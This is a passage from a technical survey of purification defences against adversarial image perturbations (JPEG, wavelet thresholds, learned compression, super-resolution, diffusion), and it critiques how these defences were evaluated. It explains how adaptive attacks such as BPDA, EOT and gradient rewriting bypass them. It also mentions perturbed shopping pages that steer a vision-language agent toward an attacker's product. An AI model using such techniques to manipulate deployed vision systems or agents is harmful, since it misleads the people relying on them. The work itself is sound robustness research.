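They also deleted random shares of FGSM perturbations pixel by pixel. At a limit of 8/255, deleting 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. They describe the perturbations as redundant, but a linear model predicts much the same result, because changing a random fifth of the pixels by 8/255 would shift the loss as much as changing all of them by 1.6/255. In a separate test on 1,000 images, complete FGSM perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255 reduced accuracy to 16% and 11%, so the original attack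 was much larger than it needed to be.

### JPEG

JPEG compression rounds coefficients instead of multiplying them by a gain. After the block-wise DCT, it replaces every coefficient $c$ by the nearest multiple of a step $Q$:

$$c'=Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/Q)$$

Quantization with step $Q$ sets coefficients smaller than $Q/2$ in magnitude to zero, which also removes any perturbation in them. It rounds larger coefficients, with an error of at most $Q/2$.

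JPEG's quantization steps are generally smaller for low frequencies than for high ones. In the standard brightness table at quality 75, they range from 5 to 61, for pixel values between 0 and 255. A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers each brightness value by 8 changes each coefficient by about 8. In smooth parts of a photograph, the high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, so rounding to the nearest multiple of 61 removes this change, whereas a step of 5 leaves it almost intact.

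For larger coefficients, rounding does not remove small perturbations on average. Suppose the clean coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, and the perturbation changes it by $d$, with $|d|<Q$. The change crosses a boundary with probability $|d|/Q$, and the output then jumps by a full step $Q$. The average change is

$$\frac{|d|}{Q}\cdot Q=|d|$$

which is exactly the change before compression. The average energy even increases, from $d^2$ to $|d|Q$. JPEG has replaced many small changes by a few large ones that, to first order, push the classifier equally far.

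In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a formula predicts which coefficients JPEG will restore exactly. If $r$ is the difference between $c$ and the nearest multiple of $Q$, the perturbation certainly disappears when

$$|d|<\frac{Q}{2}-|r|$$

The tests used a vision-language agent, a model that takes an image as input and outputs an action or an answer. The correlation between the predicted share of restored coefficients and accuracy was only 0.19 on questions about text in photographs and 0.26 on mock shopping pages. Exact restoration therefore explains only a small part of JPEG's effect. The condition also misses some restored coefficients, because it excludes larger perturbations that push a coefficient away from the nearer boundary.

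JPEG's success depends heavily on what the attacker prepared for. In the photograph test, with a limit of 8/255, accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was 67% against a set of attacks that included one optimised to survive qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 57% when Lin and colleagues added an attack optimised for qualities from 10 to 95. In the shopping-page test, where they allowed visible changes of up to 64/255, accuracy with JPEG at quality 60 was 40% against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 8% (only five of the 60 pages) against an adaptive attack that used BPDA.

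Coarse perturbations may also fail to survive compression. Low-frequency attacks made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of the 60 pages, but on only two after the photo was shrunk by half, compressed as a JPEG at quality 75 and enlarged. Attacks optimised to survive such processing still succeeded on 31 pages, down from 37.

Mustafa and colleagues found even larger differences between attacks that did not account for JPEG. They tested a ResNet-50 on attacked versions of images it had originally classified correctly. After JPEG compression, it correctly classified 81% of the images attacked with C&W but only 0.4% of those attacked with a momentum method that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. C&W perturbations are barely large enough to cause an error, so even a slight disturbance can undo them. The momentum method's perturbations had a limit of 16/255,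 and the random resizing and padding made them robust to changes in the image.

### Wavelet thresholds

Wavelet denoising can treat the sky and the foliage differently, because each wavelet coefficient belongs to a particular place. Soft thresholding shrinks every coefficient $w$ towards zero by a threshold $t$:

$$D(w)=\mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-t,\,0)$$

Natural images have a few large wavelet coefficients, mostly at edges and in texture, and many small ones. If the clean and attacked coefficients are both smaller in magnitude than the threshold $t$, soft thresholding sets both to zero, which removes the perturbation. If both are larger than $t$ in magnitude and have the same sign, it subtracts the same amount from each, so the whole perturbation survives. Soft thresholding can therefore remove the perturbation in smooth regions such as sky, but at strong edges it distorts the image without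 weakening the attack.

The threshold decides how many coefficients are in each group. An older rule, VisuShrink, uses $t=\sigma_N\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for an image with $n$ pixels, where $\sigma_N$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. For a 224 × 224 image and a noise level of 8 on the 0–255 scale, this is about 37 in every band. BayesShrink sets a separate threshold for each band:

$$t=\frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_x},\qquad \sigma_x^2=\sigma_w^2-\sigma_N^2$$

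Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the noisy image's mean squared coefficient in the band, and $\sigma_x$ is the resulting estimate for the clean image. If the noise estimate is at least as large as $\sigma_w$, BayesShrink deletes the whole band.

With the same noise level of 8, a band with $\sigma_x=4$ gets a threshold of 16, which removes most of its content. A band with $\sigma_x=40$ gets a threshold of only 1.6, so nearly all of the perturbation passes. The Wiener gain for the second band would be 0.96, which would also let most of the perturbation through. Both results occur because a method designed to preserve the image also preserves the perturbation where the image is much stronger.

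Mustafa and colleagues tried both rules and chose BayesShrink as the denoising step before super-resolution. BayesShrink assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the image. The independence assumption justifies subtracting one variance from the other, but an attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so the perturbation may be correlated with it.

The noise estimate can also fail. Denoising software commonly estimates the noise level by dividing the median absolute value of the finest diagonal wavelet coefficients by 0.6745, which works for Gaussian noise with a flat spectrum. A low-frequency attack adds little to those coefficients, so the estimate is too low. The thresholds are then also too low in the coarser bands that contain the attack.

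The perturbation's non-Gaussian distribution is probably less important, because a coarse wavelet coefficient sums many pixel changes, and if their signs are unrelated, the sum is close to Gaussian even when every change is exactly plus or minus 8/255. A more serious difference is that Gaussian noise affects large and small coefficients alike, while an adaptive attacker can concentrate the perturbation on coefficients above the threshold.

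### Learned wavelet denoisers

A neural network can replace the fixed threshold with a rule learned from images. Niu and colleagues built one that splits its internal features into wavelet bands. It compresses the fine bands into fewer channels, shrinks the coarse band, and reconstructs the image from both. They trained it on 400 ImageNet images.

On another 1,000 images with PGD perturbations of 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 54% with this network, 27% with JPEG compression and 7% with Mustafa and colleagues' wavelet denoising and super-resolution. The network reduced accuracy on clean images from 79% to 70%. All these defences were tested on perturbations computed for the classifier alone.

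Niu and colleagues also ran PGD with full access to their network, for up to 100 steps. At a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as the 59.0% in the earlier test. Knowing the defence gave the attacker almost no advantage, which suggests that the attack was weak. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The perturbations were also smaller than those against an adversarially trained classifier under the same limit. Niu and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but an attack that has trouble following the gradient could also produce smaller perturbations.

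Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, combine wavelets with a transformer. Their denoiser uses attention to combine the image with its fine wavelet bands at three scales. They chose this design because deleting the fine bands would also remove detail the classifier needs. After training the denoiser, they retrain the classifier on denoised versions of attacked images.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM, a close relative of PGD) and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. All four take steps based on the sign of a gradient. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation limit was 0.05, or about 13/255.

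A ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 75% with the denoiser alone and 83% after retraining. The undefended classifier scored 92% on clean images. Pramanick and colleagues rank their method above adversarial training, for which they report 65%, but they give no results for attacks through the denoiser, C&W or AutoAttack. Adversarial training is meant to withstand an attacker who knows the whole classifier, so the comparison provides little evidence about which defence is more robust against such an attacker.

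### Compression that invents plausible detail

Learned compression models store an image as a short code and use a neural network to reconstruct it. Some are trained for low distortion, so that each reconstruction is close to its original. Others are also trained for realism, so that the reconstructions as a group look like natural images. A model trained for realism may replace a tree's leaves with other plausible ones, which could also remove the perturbation hidden in their texture.

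*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested whether realism makes a compression defence harder to attack. It placed several compression models in front of ImageNet classifiers. Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have adjustable realism. A third comparison was between Hyperprior, trained for low distortion, and HiFiC, a related model trained for realism. JPEG and another learned model, ELIC, had only low-realism versions.

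The evaluation used white-box PGD through the compression model and several adaptive attacks. Two were forms of BPDA, one with the simplest approximation of the compression model and one with a separate network trained to imitate it. Another was designed to maximize reconstruction error, and one used gradients from a different realism setting. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy under the strongest attack on each model. MRIC was tested against fewer kinds of attack than the others.

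| Compression model | Realism | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.8% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| MRIC | High | 63.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% |
| CRDR | High | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.0% | 16.4% | 5.0% |
| JPEG | Low | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

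The more realistic version did better in every pair. Higher accuracy on clean images explains only part of the gain for MRIC and CRDR. At 4/255, the high-realism version of CRDR kept 56% of its clean accuracy, compared with 35% for the low-realism version.

These results come from attacks with only ten steps, and longer attacks lowered accuracy much further. On 5,000 images, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR at 4/255 fell from 36% after ten steps to 21% after 100 and 19% after 400. The low-realism version's accuracy fell from 16% to 8%. Realism still helped, but much less than the ten-step results suggest.

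A failed white-box attack can be misleading, as it was for Hyperprior. After 400 steps at 8/255, Hyperprior's accuracy was still 79%, but replacing its gradients with random noise gave the same result, so the gradients were evidently useless. When Räber and colleagues used the imitation network instead, ten steps reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

They argue that the advantage of realism does not come from unusable gradients of this kind. As evidence, they found that the standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was 0.33 for CRDR with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so realism didn't make the loss surface rougher. But both values are about six times that of the classifier alone, so even the 400-step attack may have missed some successful perturbations.

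Räber and colleagues suggest that the benefit arises because realistic outputs stay close to the classifier's training images and because invented details obscure the perturbation. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two effects, but comparing the surviving perturbation at low and high realism would show whether the model removes more of the attack or only gives the classifier images closer to its training data.

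The white-box perturbations mainly affected the edges of objects, and the attack had difficulty spreading noise evenly across the picture. Wavelet thresholding is also weak at edges, because it leaves the large coefficients there almost unchanged. A compression model must preserve edges too, to keep objects recognisable.

Räber and colleagues also used high-realism CRDR to preprocess the inputs to eleven leading classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and it reduced the accuracy of all of them.

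## Removal by super-resolution

A super-resolution network enlarges an image and adds its estimate of detail that was too fine for the original grid, whereas a filter can only keep or weaken what is already there. Some defences pass the enlarged image to the classifier, while others shrink it back to its original size first. This choice matters because enlargement alone changes how a classifier responds to a perturbation.

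### What enlargement does to the spectrum

The ideal way to double an image's width and height is to pad its spectrum with zeros. Every wave in the image, including those of the perturbation, keeps the same number of cycles but spans twice as many pixels, so its frequency in cycles per pixel halves. For example, a wave that repeated every 2.5 pixels (0.4 cycles per pixel) now repeats every 5 pixels (0.2 cycles per pixel).

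The filters in a convolutional classifier have a fixed size in pixels, so they respond differently to the wave once it is enlarged. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 multiplies a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel by $\cos^2(\pi f)$. It keeps 10% of the wave's amplitude before enlargement, when $f = 0.4$, and 65% after, when $f = 0.2$. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels multiplies the amplitude by $2\sin(\pi f)$, which is 1.90 before enlargement and 1.18 after. Enlargement therefore makes the perturbation stronger in some of the classifier's features and weaker in others.

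Doubling the image's size can spoil an attack. To raise the loss efficiently, the attacker aligns each frequency component of the perturbation with the classifier's gradient at the original size. The gradient is different at the doubled size, so some components will now lower the loss. If the phases of the perturbation and the new gradient were unrelated, the components' effects on the loss would mostly cancel. The classifier's ability to recognize the object suffers less, presumably because the training photographs show objects at many sizes.

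An attacker who knows about the enlargement can bypass this defense. Padding with zeros is a linear operation, so the attacker can compute the gradient through it exactly and build a perturbation for the doubled image size.

Most software uses simpler methods, which leave the false high-frequency copies that Agnihotri and colleagues describe. Nearest-neighbour enlargement turns every pixel into a 2 × 2 block. Along one row, it multiplies a wave with $f$ cycles per new pixel by $\cos(\pi f)$, and linear interpolation multiplies it by $\cos^2(\pi f)$. The false copy appears at $0.5-f$, and the same formulas evaluated at that frequency give its strength. The table shows the results for a wave that had 0.4 cycles per pixel before enlargement.

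| Method | Amplitude of the original wave (0.2) | Amplitude of the false wave (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding the spectrum with zeros | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81% | 59% |
| Linear interpolation | 65% | 35% |

A coarse wave of 0.02 cycles per pixel keeps at least 99.9% of its amplitude with all three methods. Linear interpolation also blurs the image slightly, which weakens a fine perturbation more than most of the picture.

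Super-resolution networks fill the new frequencies with estimated detail, but the layers that enlarge the image can leave periodic patterns. One common layer, pixel shuffle, interleaves values from separate feature channels. If one channel is generally brighter than the next, a fine grid appears. Another, the transposed convolution, spreads each value over a small patch and adds the patches where they overlap. With a filter three pixels wide and steps of two, every other pixel in a row receives two contributions and the pixels between them receive only one. These patterns appear in the spectrum as regularly spaced peaks.

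### Wavelet denoising followed by super-resolution

Mustafa and colleagues' defence first separates brightness from colour, shrinks the wavelet coefficients with BayesShrink and converts the result back to an ordinary colour image. EDSR, a super-resolution network trained on high-resolution photographs, then doubles the image's width and height, and the classifier receives the enlarged image. Neither EDSR nor the classifier needs further training.

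They tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet images for each of three classifiers, choosing only images that the classifier labelled correctly. All the perturbations targeted the classifier alone. The attacks included I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and MDI²FGSM, the momentum method with random resizing and padding from the previous section. Both had a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives accuracy for Inception v3, a convolutional network.

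| Attack | No defence | Wavelets only | Super-resolution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 31.7% | 57.3% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.5% | 32.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| I-FGSM | 11.4% | 76.4% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| C&W | 0.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| MDI²FGSM | 0.6% | 5.8% | 27.1% | 31.7% |

The other two classifiers gave similar results. ResNet-50 reached 93.1% under C&W and 31.9% under MDI²FGSM, and Inception-ResNet v2 reached 95.6% and 35.6%. Super-resolution contributed most of the recovery in every case.

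The attacks that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy the most were not always the hardest to undo. C&W reduced accuracy to almost zero, yet the defence restored nearly all of it. FGSM at 10/255 left 30.5% of the images correctly classified, but the defence recovered fewer of the misclassified ones. Mustafa and colleagues explain that iterative attacks fit the attacked classifier too closely and transfer poorly. This explanation is plausible because enlarging the image has an effect similar to slightly changing the classifier. MDI²FGSM resizes the image during the attack, and its perturbations are accordingly much harder to remove.

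I-FGSM may also have been weak. An iterative attack with a limit of 16/255 would normally reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to about zero, but here it left 11.4%. Niu and colleagues measured 7% accuracy for the same defence under PGD at half this limit, which also suggests that I-FGSM was weak.

A small test of the enlargement factor, on 500 images, shows what limits the defence when the attack is easy to undo.

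| Enlargement factor | Clean images | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Accuracy under C&W is nearly the same as on clean images at every upscaling factor. At factors of 3 and 4, almost all the errors therefore come from restoration distortion or the unfamiliar image size rather than the surviving perturbation. Mustafa and colleagues attribute these errors to the extra high-frequency content, but the cause may instead be that objects are three or four times their usual size in pixels.

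The choice of super-resolution network made less difference. SR-ResNet and SR-GAN, which have the same architecture, restored accuracy under C&W to 93.3% and 91.3%, compared with 95.6% for EDSR. SR-GAN, whose training rewards realistic-looking detail, scored lower than SR-ResNet on clean images and under every attack. Räber and colleagues found that realism helped in compression models, but they tested attackers who knew the defence.

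### Whether added detail removes the attack

According to Mustafa and colleagues, super-resolution works mainly because it adds high-frequency information to the image. Their spectral evidence is the DCT of one bird photograph in clean, attacked and restored versions. The attacked version contains more high-frequency energy than the clean one, and the restored version has a smoother spectrum with still more fine detail. They conclude that the added detail smooths the image's frequency response and that super-resolution destroys the adversarial pattern.

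One image cannot establish this, especially one attacked with MDI²FGSM at 16/255, the attack against which the defence works worst. Inception v3 still misclassified about two thirds of the images attacked this way after restoration, so a spectrum like the one shown can't be a reliable sign that the defence has worked.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of error. Mustafa and colleagues subtract the clean image from the restored attacked image and describe the difference as leftover noise with some reinforced edges. That difference includes both the surviving perturbation and the distortion introduced by the restoration.

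A more basic problem with the explanation is that adding high frequencies does not in itself cancel the perturbation. Waves at different frequencies add independently, so new detail above the old frequency limit leaves the perturbation's waves unchanged. The network could still remove the perturbation by changing the original frequencies, and the added detail could change the classifier's response.

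Their tests of plain resizing give better evidence about the cause. They again used Inception v3, with 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels from a NIPS (now NeurIPS) competition.

| Attack | No defence | Nearest-neighbour enlargement | Nearest-neighbour enlargement, then shrinking | Super-resolution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 90.4% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 22.1% | 74.2% | 25.9% | 87.1% |
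| FGSM, 10/255 | 23.1% | 52.9% | 16.8% | 69.8% |
| I-FGSM | 10.1% | 86.4% | 45.9% | 89.7% |
| C&W | 0.3% | 82.5% | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| MDI²FGSM | 0.6% | 16.1% | 3.8% | 26.1% |

Nearest-neighbour enlargement estimates no detail, yet it achieved 91% of the gain from super-resolution under C&W. Its share was smaller under harder attacks, at 64% for FGSM at 10/255 and 61% for MDI²FGSM. EDSR therefore contributes, but most of the recovery does not require it. Plain enlargement also reduced accuracy on clean images less than EDSR did.

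Nearest-neighbour enlargement did better than linear or bicubic interpolation under every attack, although it produces the strongest false waves. This is more favourable to the high-frequency explanation, because the order should be reversed if smoothing away the perturbation were the main cause. The false waves might disturb the attack, or the smoother methods might remove detail the classifier needs. The differences were mostly a few percentage points.

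The column for enlarging and then shrinking looks wrong. After nearest-neighbour enlargement, shrinking by the same method picks one of the four identical copies of each pixel, so it should return the exact original image and leave accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy under C&W rose from 0.3% to 44.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.9% to 93.5%.

Rounding to 8 bits could undo some C&W perturbations, but it should not affect clean images that already have 8 bits per value, so something else must have changed the images. A resizing routine whose two grids do not line up would explain both changes. Whatever the cause, it may also have affected the figures for plain enlargement. The 82.5% under C&W is still far above 44.4%, so the larger size probably helped, but the table doesn't show exactly how much.

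### Attacks on the complete defence

Mustafa and colleagues' results on the NIPS images contradict their conclusion that the defence "operates equally well for black and white-box attacks".

| Attack | Attacker knows only the classifier | Attacker knows the whole defence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 79.9% | 49.5% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| I-FGSM, 16/255 | 90.1% | 30.7% |
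| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 89.8% | 30.6% |

Even the lower figures may be too high. An iterative attack at 16/255 reduced accuracy only about five percentage points more than a single-step attack at 10/255. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when many small steps hardly improve on one large step, because this suggests that the attack is not following the gradient well. Mustafa and colleagues say that their defence passes this check, but the results they cite come from attacks on undefended classifiers.

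They also ran BPDA and EOT attacks and concluded that neither substantially broke the defence. PGD with EOT at 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 8.9%, whereas a single FGSM step at 2/255, using the defence's ordinary gradient, had lowered it by about 30 percentage points. An attack with many steps and four times the perturbation limit should have done much more damage, so the EOT attack can't have been working properly. In any case, wavelet shrinkage and EDSR are deterministic, so EOT has nothing to average over.

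Attackers hardly need BPDA either. Mustafa and colleagues call their pipeline non-differentiable, but soft thresholding has a slope of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, and lacks a derivative only at the two points where the slope changes. Classifiers contain many similar kinks, and attackers routinely differentiate through them. EDSR is an ordinary neural network with a usable gradient.

In a transfer test, a classifier reached 73% to 85% accuracy on restored images whose PGD perturbations of 8/255 had been computed on a different classifier. Without the accuracy before restoration, we can't tell how much of this was due to the defence, since many perturbations transfer poorly even without one.

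Mustafa and colleagues also trained a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 on clean images, images attacked with FGSM, and super-resolved versions of the attacked images. Against white-box PGD with a limit of 0.02 (about 5/255), its accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 7.8% without the super-resolved images and 6.0% without any adversarial training. The classifier was still very weak, probably largely because it was trained against only a single-step attack.

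### Enlarging and shrinking back

*Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called PuriFlow. It doubles the image's size with a super-resolution network, shrinks it back to the original size, passes it through a diffusion model and then classifies it. All the models are ready-made.

The classifier receives an image of the usual size, so a change of scale cannot explain any protection. New fine detail cannot explain it either if the image is downsampled properly, because that removes everything above the original frequency limit. Any protection must then come from the network's effect on the frequencies that were already there. Poor downsampling could also alias some of the new detail into that range, which would disturb the perturbation too.

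Super-resolution alone had a moderate effect in tests by Park and colleagues, who attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, without taking the defence into account. It raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 30.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 73.7%. A short diffusion step alone gave about 38% under attack, and the two together gave 49.9%. Mustafa and colleagues had reported about 90% for super-resolution alone on the same network design under I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Both the attack and the final image size differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which mattered more.

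Park and colleagues compared the internal features that a VGG-19 network computes for a restored image with those for the original. In the early layers, which respond to small details such as edges and texture, super-resolution brought the features closer to the original than diffusion did, however much noise the diffusion step used. Diffusion is known to alter such details, so starting it from an image closer to the original may well produce a closer result, which would explain why the two steps help each other.

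This measure may favour super-resolution, however, because many super-resolution networks learn by reducing differences in VGG features, as Park and colleagues explain. Their theoretical argument is also limited. It assumes an ideal super-resolution network that returns any degraded image to the neighbourhood of natural images, but the question is whether real networks do this for an image designed to fool them.

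The defence was tested against several attacks designed to account for it. DiffPure is a widely used diffusion purifier, and iterated one-shot denoising is a faster alternative. DiffAttack is designed to get usable gradients through long diffusion processes.

| Attack | Images and classifier | Purifier | Purifier alone | With super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | DiffPure | 81.4% | 83.0% |
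| BPDA with EOT, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Iterated denoising | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| PGD with EOT, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Iterated denoising | 59.4% | 60.8% |
| DiffAttack | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | DiffPure | 45.3% | 59.5% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DiffPure | 40.9% | 52.9% |
| DiffAttack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DiffPure | 28.1% | 43.8% |

In several cases, the choice of attack changes these figures far more than super-resolution does. For the same CIFAR-10 classifier and iterated denoising, accuracy with super-resolution was 91.0% under BPDA and 60.8% under PGD, which used gradients of the whole defence. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness. Park and colleagues list adversarially trained classifiers of the same size that reach up to 66.0% under the same attack.

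The gain from super-resolution under that PGD attack was 1.4 percentage points. Evaluators often use only 512 images for attacks that need this much computation, and the gain on a set that size would be about seven images. The gains under AutoAttack and DiffAttack were much larger, but part of the AutoAttack gain may come from the diffusion settings, because Park and colleagues used somewhat less noise with super-resolution than without it.

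Wavelet denoising, a simpler first step than super-resolution, worked nearly as well. Used in place of super-resolution before a longer diffusion step, it gave 68.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 68.7% to 69.5% for four super-resolution networks. The attack in this test targeted only the classifier. Super-resolution had a larger advantage on clean images, with 71.7% to 73.3% accuracy against 71.2%, so its main benefit may be that it distorts the image less.

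They also passed attacked images through super-resolution up to three times without diffusion. Accuracy under attack rose and then levelled off, while accuracy on clean images fell. The average squared distance to the original image kept growing, even as the classifier's loss decreased. This distance includes distortion from the restoration itself, which apparently accumulated with every pass.

### Blurring before super-resolution

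Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur the image to weaken the perturbation before applying super-resolution. They call this step adversarial anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing usually means blurring an image before shrinking it, so that fine waves do not turn into false coarse ones, but here the image keeps its size.

For ImageNet, the blur replaces each pixel with the average of the other 14 pixels in a block 3 pixels high and 5 wide. For CIFAR-10, it averages a 2 × 2 block. ResShift, a diffusion-based super-resolution model, then reconstructs a sharp image in 15 steps. Finally, the defence resizes the result for the classifier.

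If the perturbation changes pixels independently, a blur that averages 14 pixels leaves 1/14 of the perturbation's energy, or 27% of its amplitude. Averaging four pixels leaves a quarter of the energy. Dai and colleagues say that leaving out the central pixel is effective because attacks act on individual pixels. However, including that pixel would barely alter the blur's frequency response, changing the gain by less than 0.1 at every frequency.

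Coarse perturbations pass through the blur much more easily. A wave with 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image keeps 84% of its amplitude if it varies from left to right and 95% if it varies from top to bottom. Guo and colleagues successfully attacked every ImageNet image in their tests using only waves up to about this frequency, and the blur would remove little of such an attack.

Dai and colleagues tested each step separately on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

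| Processing | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Conversion to whole-number pixel values | 38.3% |
| Super-resolution only | 41.2% |
| Blur only | 55.9% |
| Blur and super-resolution | 67.6% |

Accuracy on clean images was 75.3% with both steps. The first row is surprising, because converting pixel values to whole numbers changes each one by at most 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. If this restored 38% of the images, many of the attacked images must have been only just misclassified. The defence also converts the blurred image to whole numbers before super-resolution. If the test of super-resolution alone included this conversion, the network itself added only about three percentage points. The network was clearly more useful after the blur, which had removed detail for it to reconstruct.

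The shape of the filter mattered less. A standard 3 × 3 Gaussian blur gave 66.9% accuracy under attack and a slightly higher 76.2% on clean images. A larger 5 × 5 average raised accuracy under attack to 68.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 70.7%.

Dai and colleagues turned ResShift into a deblurring model by training it further to recover clean images from copies blurred with the same filter. They added an objective that separated attacked images from images with random noise. This training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.6% to 68.8% on ImageNet and from 82.0% to 85.6% for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. ResShift's original training had used only ImageNet, which may explain the larger gain on CIFAR-10.

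The adaptive tests are much less convincing. Dai and colleagues report 80.9% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT at 8/255 and 66.9% on ImageNet at 4/255, and describe the setting as white-box. But their blur uses in-place operations, which overwrite values in memory so that the software cannot trace the gradient, and the attack used only the gradient of the diffusion model. They present the blocked gradient as improving robustness.

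An attacker can still find the gradient when the software is blocked from computing it. The blur is a linear filter whose 3 × 5 kernel looks the same after a half turn, so the attacker only has to apply the same blur to the gradient that arrives from the super-resolution model. Anyone who knows the defence could rewrite the blur step in a few lines of code. The reported accuracies are therefore best read as results against an attacker who has left out part of the defence.

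Dai and colleagues also argue that ResShift separates its output from the perturbation because it runs the entire diffusion process, whereas other purifiers begin partway through. This argument would suit a generator that started from pure noise. But ResShift starts from the blurred attacked image with noise added, and the same image guides every later step, so the perturbation can influence the result through both the starting point and the guidance.

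### Attacks on restoration networks

An attacker can also try to make a restoration network produce a bad picture, without involving a classifier. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Image Destruction*, did this with 16 networks for colouring, deblurring, denoising, enlarging and translating images. For a network $T$, their gradient attack looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$\|T(x+\delta)-T(x)\|_2$$

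This is the size of the surviving perturbation, so the attack directly tests whether a network reduces or amplifies a small change designed against it.

Choi and colleagues measure image differences with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-20\log_{10}(\text{root-mean-square error})$$

in decibels, so a lower value means a larger difference. They divide the PSNR of the attacked input by that of the resulting output and call the ratio the vulnerability index. A value of 1 means that the output changed as much as the input, and higher values mean that the network amplified the change.

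With perturbations limited to 8/255, the index was clearly above 1 for all tasks except denoising. Random noise of the same size gave values near 1. Choi and colleagues explain that denoisers learn to remove anything unrelated to the picture, while the other networks recover hidden detail and amplify the perturbation in the process. But an index near 1 means that the perturbation survived at roughly its original strength, so the denoisers did not remove the attack.

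Choi and colleagues then limited the attack to either the lowest or the highest quarter of the DCT frequency range in each direction. The deblurring network, DeepDeblur, was more vulnerable to the low-frequency attack, while the super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to the high-frequency one. According to them, this is because a deblurring network has to work from the coarse content of a blurred image, while a super-resolution network uses the finest detail available to estimate still finer texture.

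Both attacks noticeably changed EDSR's output. The low-frequency attack ranked lower for super-resolution partly because it also did more visible damage to the input. The index also divides one logarithm by another, so two networks that amplify the error by the same factor can have different indices. A network that lowers PSNR from 35 to 25 decibels has an index of 1.4, and one that lowers it from 25 to 15 has an index of 1.7. The index is therefore a rough guide when the inputs differ in quality, as they did here.

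These results matter for purification because an adaptive attacker can exploit any amplification in the restoration network. If the network enlarges a perturbation in a direction that affects the classifier, the defended system can be more sensitive in that direction than the classifier alone. Replacing super-resolution with deblurring might only move the weakness to lower frequencies. The fine-tuned model of Dai and colleagues would be a natural case to test, although its weak frequencies may differ from DeepDeblur's because it undoes a known small blur, while DeepDeblur handles motion blur.

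In *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly super-resolution fails as the perturbation grows. They trained several networks on pairs of photographs taken at different zoom settings, then attacked the networks with ten gradient steps. The table gives the PSNR between EDSR's output and the true high-resolution photograph.

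| Perturbation limit | PSNR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29.22 dB |
| 1/255 | 28.47 dB |
| 2/255 | 26.18 dB |
| 4/255 | 21.09 dB |
| 8/255 | 16.77 dB |

On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, EDSR's typical error rose from about 9 on clean images to about 37 on attacked ones, so the surviving perturbation must account for at least 28. That is three and a half times the largest change the attacker could make to any input value. The figure is approximate because it comes from an average in decibels. Mustafa and colleagues used the same network design to remove perturbations, but with different training and an enlargement factor of 2 instead of 4.

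Yue and colleagues also examined the features inside an attacked super-resolution network. The features' high-frequency DCT coefficients were larger than those for clean images, and their mid-frequency coefficients were smaller. They therefore designed a defence that randomly deletes some high frequencies from both the image and the features. It always keeps frequencies below a threshold of 43% to 50% of the maximum. A detector switches the deletion off for images that appear clean.

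For frequencies above the threshold, the published formula seems to contradict the text. According to the text, the highest frequencies are the most likely to contain the attack. But the formula keeps each frequency with a probability equal to its relative distance from zero, so the highest would always stay. Either the formula or the explanation of the mask may be wrong.

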